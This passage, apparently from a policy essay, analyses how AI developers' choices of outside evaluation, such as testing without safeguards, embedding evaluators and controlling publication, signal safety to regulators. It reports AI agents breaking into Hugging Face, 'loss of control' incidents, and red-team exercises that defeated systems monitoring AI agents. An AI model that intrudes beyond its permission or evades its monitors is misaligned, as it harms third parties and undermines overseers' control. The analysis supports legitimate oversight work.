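| Elicitation | Good tools, a large budget and skilled staff | The set-up, if the report describes it, but rarely whether more effort would have found more |
| Attempts | Many for each task | The reported number, but not any runs left out |
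| Safeguards | Switched off | Often stated in the report, but hard to confirm |
| Access | Training data, internal records, the model's raw reasoning and staff | The agreed terms, if published, but not everything the developer held back |
| Evaluator | Expert, independent and not paid by the developer | The name, and often who pays |
| Publication | The evaluator decides what to publish | The agreed terms, if published, but a blocked report may leave no trace |

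The version of the model tested matters too. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said that outside testers of its o3 model received early checkpoints (versions saved during training) and candidates for the final release. The testers included the US and UK government AI safety institutes.

Outsiders can credit a developer for choosing a rigorous evaluation only if they can tell it was rigorous. If they know only the evaluator's name, a developer with something to hide can invite a respected evaluator and give it little to examine. The name is therefore weak evidence of rigour unless the terms of the evaluator's work are also public.

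### Tests before release

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards) and access to the raw chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out while working on a task. But METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. Because of these restrictions, Blackwell's ordering may not rank this evaluation against a shallower one that the evaluator could publish freely.

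A developer has more to lose from testing without safeguards if its model has dangerous abilities. Suppose one model can help plan a cyberattack but a filter blocks such requests, while another model has no such ability. Both may pass a test with safeguards on, but only the second passes without them. If the filter works well, however, the first developer's product may be no more dangerous to the public. A developer's willingness to remove safeguards for a test is therefore better evidence about its model's abilities than about the safety of its product.

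Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that Anthropic ran some of its tests on a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Outside organisations also tested the model. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, quotes the UK AI Security Institute's judgement that it could attack small, weakly secured company networks once it had access to them.

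A developer that expected worse findings would have had more reason to avoid the institute, particularly because it is part of a government. But outside testing has become routine for the leading developers. OpenAI, for example, reports that it has supported independent evaluations of early checkpoints since GPT-4, and that outsiders tested GPT-5 for deception, offensive hacking and several other risks. Agreeing to outside testing therefore reveals little, and a regulator would learn more if a developer stopped.

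A developer reveals more if it invites back a critic. In May 2026, METR reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on the danger of models automating AI research. METR had some non-public evidence and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR (2026) also published an updated review, which anticipated changes to Anthropic's public report. According to *Updates*, METR's list of its publications, METR reviewed the same part of Anthropic's next report in November. By then, Anthropic knew that METR was willing to criticise it in public. A developer that expected the second review to go badly would have had good reason not to repeat the process.

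### The pledges to embed evaluators

In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House document later that month, which included a promise to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. Because all six signed, a signature does not distinguish one company from another.

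CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, discussed commitments of this kind in a 2023 study of costly signals in AI. It defined a costly signal as a statement or action for which the sender pays a price if it backs down, and distinguished four kinds:

- **Tying hands** means making a public commitment, for example to test AI models.
- **Sunk costs** are built in from the start, as with a large investment in test facilities.
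- **Instalment costs** fall due later, as with continuing verification of AI systems.
- **Reducible costs** come up front but can shrink over time, as with investment in more interpretable models.

CSET studied how governments and companies can show that they mean what they promise, which differs from showing that their systems are safe. Even if breaking a pledge would seriously harm any developer that made it, safe and risky developers may be equally willing to make it.

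Honouring the pledge is better evidence of safety than making it. Suppose that public pressure leads all developers to make the pledge, and that 60% of safer developers and 30% of riskier ones honour it in full. A regulator that initially gives a developer a 50% chance of being one of the safer ones should not change that estimate after hearing the pledge. It should raise the estimate to 67% if the developer honours the pledge in full and lower it to 36% if the developer falls short.

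#### What the companies have done

Anthropic announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the aim as closing the gap between what evaluators understand about the company's systems and what the company does. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. A source told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open in the negotiations.

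OpenAI followed on 16 November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger thezvi quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The table compares them with METR's terms at Anthropic. OpenAI can redact confidential information from its assessors' reports.

| Arrangement | What the evaluators can examine | Terms of publication |
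|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems, but not customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No veto over findings on risk; narrow redactions, which METR can question in public |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | Two reports; OpenAI cannot redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Records and versions of the model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Findings, after redaction |
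| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models, and OpenAI's own alignment tests and their results | No public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models, including during training | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Critics quickly pointed out that these terms fall short of what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that nobody has access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees. The story, Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), also reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Three safety researchers recently fired by OpenAI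 said they feared it was retreating from the promise. They know the company well but are in dispute with it.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Apollo has also kept the right to explain its limits in public. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee has said, Apollo may be unable to publish it, but it can report the refusal. A regulator can then see that something is missing, as it can when a company registers a trial and never reports the result.

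#### Would a riskier developer have paid more?

Inviting evaluators should cost a riskier developer more, because the evaluators are more likely to find a serious problem. The difference in cost depends on who controls publication. Suppose evaluators would find a serious problem at 60% of riskier developers and 20% of safer ones. Hosting them costs 5 units of money, a published problem costs another 50, and a reputation for openness is worth 20.

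| Who controls publication | Riskier developer's expected cost | Safer developer's expected cost | Who accepts evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluator | 35 | 15 | Only safer developers |
| The developer, which blocks nine bad findings in ten | 8 | 6 | Both |

On these figures, accepting evaluators separates the two types only if the developer cannot suppress what they find. A developer that knows where its problems are can also use control over scope to keep evaluators away from them, which can have the same effect as a veto. A delay before publication has a milder effect. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix flaws before the findings are published. This may prevent criminals from exploiting a flaw, but it also makes the news less damaging to a developer with many flaws.

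METR's terms at Anthropic are therefore closer to those a riskier developer would avoid. But OpenAI could have other reasons for offering less, such as protecting trade secrets or limiting legal exposure. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued the company in the same week as the announcement. The state's attorney general described 80 incidents as a "loss of control". A developer facing such a suit might restrict outsiders on its lawyers' advice, whatever it believed about its systems.

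Anthropic's own arrangements also vary. Its other evaluators have less access, and those in the lowest of its three tiers need its approval to publish. It pays one of them, the consulting firm Accenture, directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations. A regulator that knew only that Anthropic had embedded evaluators could not tell which of these arrangements applied.

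In March, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In October, METR reported on a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, carried out by a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit. New vulnerabilities came to light in both exercises, and METR made both public. The two companies now offer quite different levels of embedded access, but both allowed much the same test, so allowing it does little to show which is safer.

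### The closest theory

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study a regulator that cannot observe how much harm a developer expects from its product. The developer can release an algorithm to everyone at once or first try it on a limited group of users, which they call beta testing. If it releases the algorithm to μ users, the chance of learning about the risks is:

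> chance of learning = (μ / κ)^α, for μ below κ

κ is the number of users needed to be certain of learning something, and α determines how quickly smaller samples become useful. If κ is 10,000 and α is 0.5, a test on 2,500 users has a 50% chance of producing information.

Guerreiro and colleagues assume that developers are more optimistic than society about the harm their algorithms will do to others. A tax on actual harm then fails to correct developers' incentives, because an optimistic developer expects to pay little. A tax on expected harm can correct the decision about full release but may cause too much experimentation beforehand. They propose that the regulator either approve release or require a beta test of a specified size, then permit full release or withdraw the algorithm after the test.

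Without regulation, their developer releases to everyone at once if the price users will pay covers the harm it expects to suffer itself. Suppose users would pay 10 each. A developer that expects to lose 6 per user releases immediately, while one that expects to lose 14 runs a beta test first. Choosing to test would then suggest that the developer is worried about harm, the opposite of the pattern in Hedlund's model. Nobody in this market rewards a developer for testing, so it tests only to inform itself. The regulator doesn't infer worry from the decision to test, because the model assumes that developers and society hold their different beliefs "dogmatically".

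In *Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, the evaluator chooses the test. The evaluator wants a model that performs well on every task that matters to society, but it knows only some of those tasks. If it publishes a fixed list, the developer has no incentive to improve on anything else. The evaluator can do better by keeping its list secret and drawing one task at random, because the developer then prepares for every task it thinks might come up, which may include tasks the evaluator has never thought of.

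Truong and colleagues prove a limit on how far the resulting model can fall short of the best possible one:

> shortfall ≤ 4*B* × distance between the developer's expectations and society's priorities

*B* is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on a task. The distance is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is zero if the developer expects each task to come up exactly as often as it matters to society.

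The protection weakens as developers learn which tasks the evaluator tends to choose. Under some further assumptions, the limit becomes 4*B* × *m*/(*m* + *n*), where *n* is the number of possible tasks and *m* is the number of draws the developer has seen. With 100 possible tasks and five revealed per round, the limit reaches half its maximum after 20 rounds. Using fewer tasks per round would slow this learning but make the scores noisier, so the evaluator also has to keep finding new tasks.

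The same reasoning applies to METR's work at OpenAI. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it examines, so OpenAI cannot be sure where METR will look. But OpenAI knows that this first assessment leaves out its other runs.

Neither paper models a developer that signals its safety through the rigour of its evaluations. The models from earlier sections don't describe AI developers, so they apply here only by analogy.

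Guerreiro and colleagues also cite a 2024 model by Callander and Li in which firms know more than the regulator about a technology's effects. In the model, more competition between firms makes it harder for the regulator to get reliable information from them, so the regulator is less likely to approve useful innovations.

### Why the choices are hard to interpret

A developer may know little about the risk its own model poses. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the specific settings of the test. Developers face that difficulty too. But signalling requires only that the developer have a better estimate than the regulator, and a developer that has watched its model through training and internal use probably does. If its estimate is only slightly better, its choice of test can reveal very little.

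Money and expertise also affect rigour, and the richest developers tend to build the most capable systems. Suppose that large developers build half of all models and small developers build the other half, and that 40% of the large developers' models are dangerous, compared with 10% of the small developers'. If large developers choose a rigorous evaluation 80% of the time and small ones 20%, regardless of the danger, 34% of the rigorously evaluated models are dangerous, compared with 16% of the others. The rigorous choice looks like a bad sign, even though a regulator who already knows the developer's size learns nothing more about risk from it. Comparing developers with similar resources and equally capable models removes this error.

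Evaluators have limited resources too, so a shallow evaluation may reflect a shortage of skilled evaluators. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI in total and had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents they considered less reliable than people.

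Rigorous tests also produce more alarming findings. Suppose one developer's systems have 20 serious flaws and its evaluators find 90% of them, while another's have 40 and its evaluators find 30%. The first developer would have 18 flaws to report and the second would have 12. Anyone who judged developers only by the number of published flaws would prefer the second, more dangerous developer, and developers who expected to be judged this way would test less.

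The regulator can correct for this by considering how rigorous each developer's test was, but it should still take the findings into account, because riskier developers avoid rigorous tests for fear of a bad result.

There are also very few developers to compare. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations, 12 of them in partnership with a developer and all 12 on models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, which METR tested after release without the developers' involvement, so those tests are not evidence of what the developers would have chosen.

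A regulator cannot estimate from two developers how often safe and risky ones choose each kind of test, but it can follow one developer over time. If a company that has always allowed tests without safeguards refuses one for its next model, its wealth and general policy are unlikely to explain the change. The regulator could then ask about the refusal, since the new model might be more dangerous or the company's lawyers might have become more cautious.

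### How compulsory audits would change the signal

From 2028, Illinois will require audits of the AI developers its law covers. Having an audit will then reveal nothing about those developers, just as it revealed nothing about British companies that had to be audited before 2004. Developers will still be able to exceed the minimum, and a regulator could learn something from which ones do. For example, if the law required only an annual review of documents, a developer could choose to let auditors question any employee as well.

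A developer that expects an audit in 2028 anyway gives up less by accepting one early. But a developer with serious problems still gains from waiting, because it can use the time to fix or hide them. A voluntary audit in 2026 should therefore be stronger evidence that a developer has no serious problems than one accepted a few weeks before the 2028 deadline.

Compulsory audits could also show whether developers' earlier choices of evaluation were useful evidence. If auditors apply the same standard to every developer, a regulator can compare those that volunteered for rigorous evaluations with those that did not. The comparison would cover only a few companies, and some volunteers might do well because the earlier evaluations helped them fix problems. To separate that effect from the signal, the auditors would need to know what the earlier evaluators found and what each company has changed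 since.
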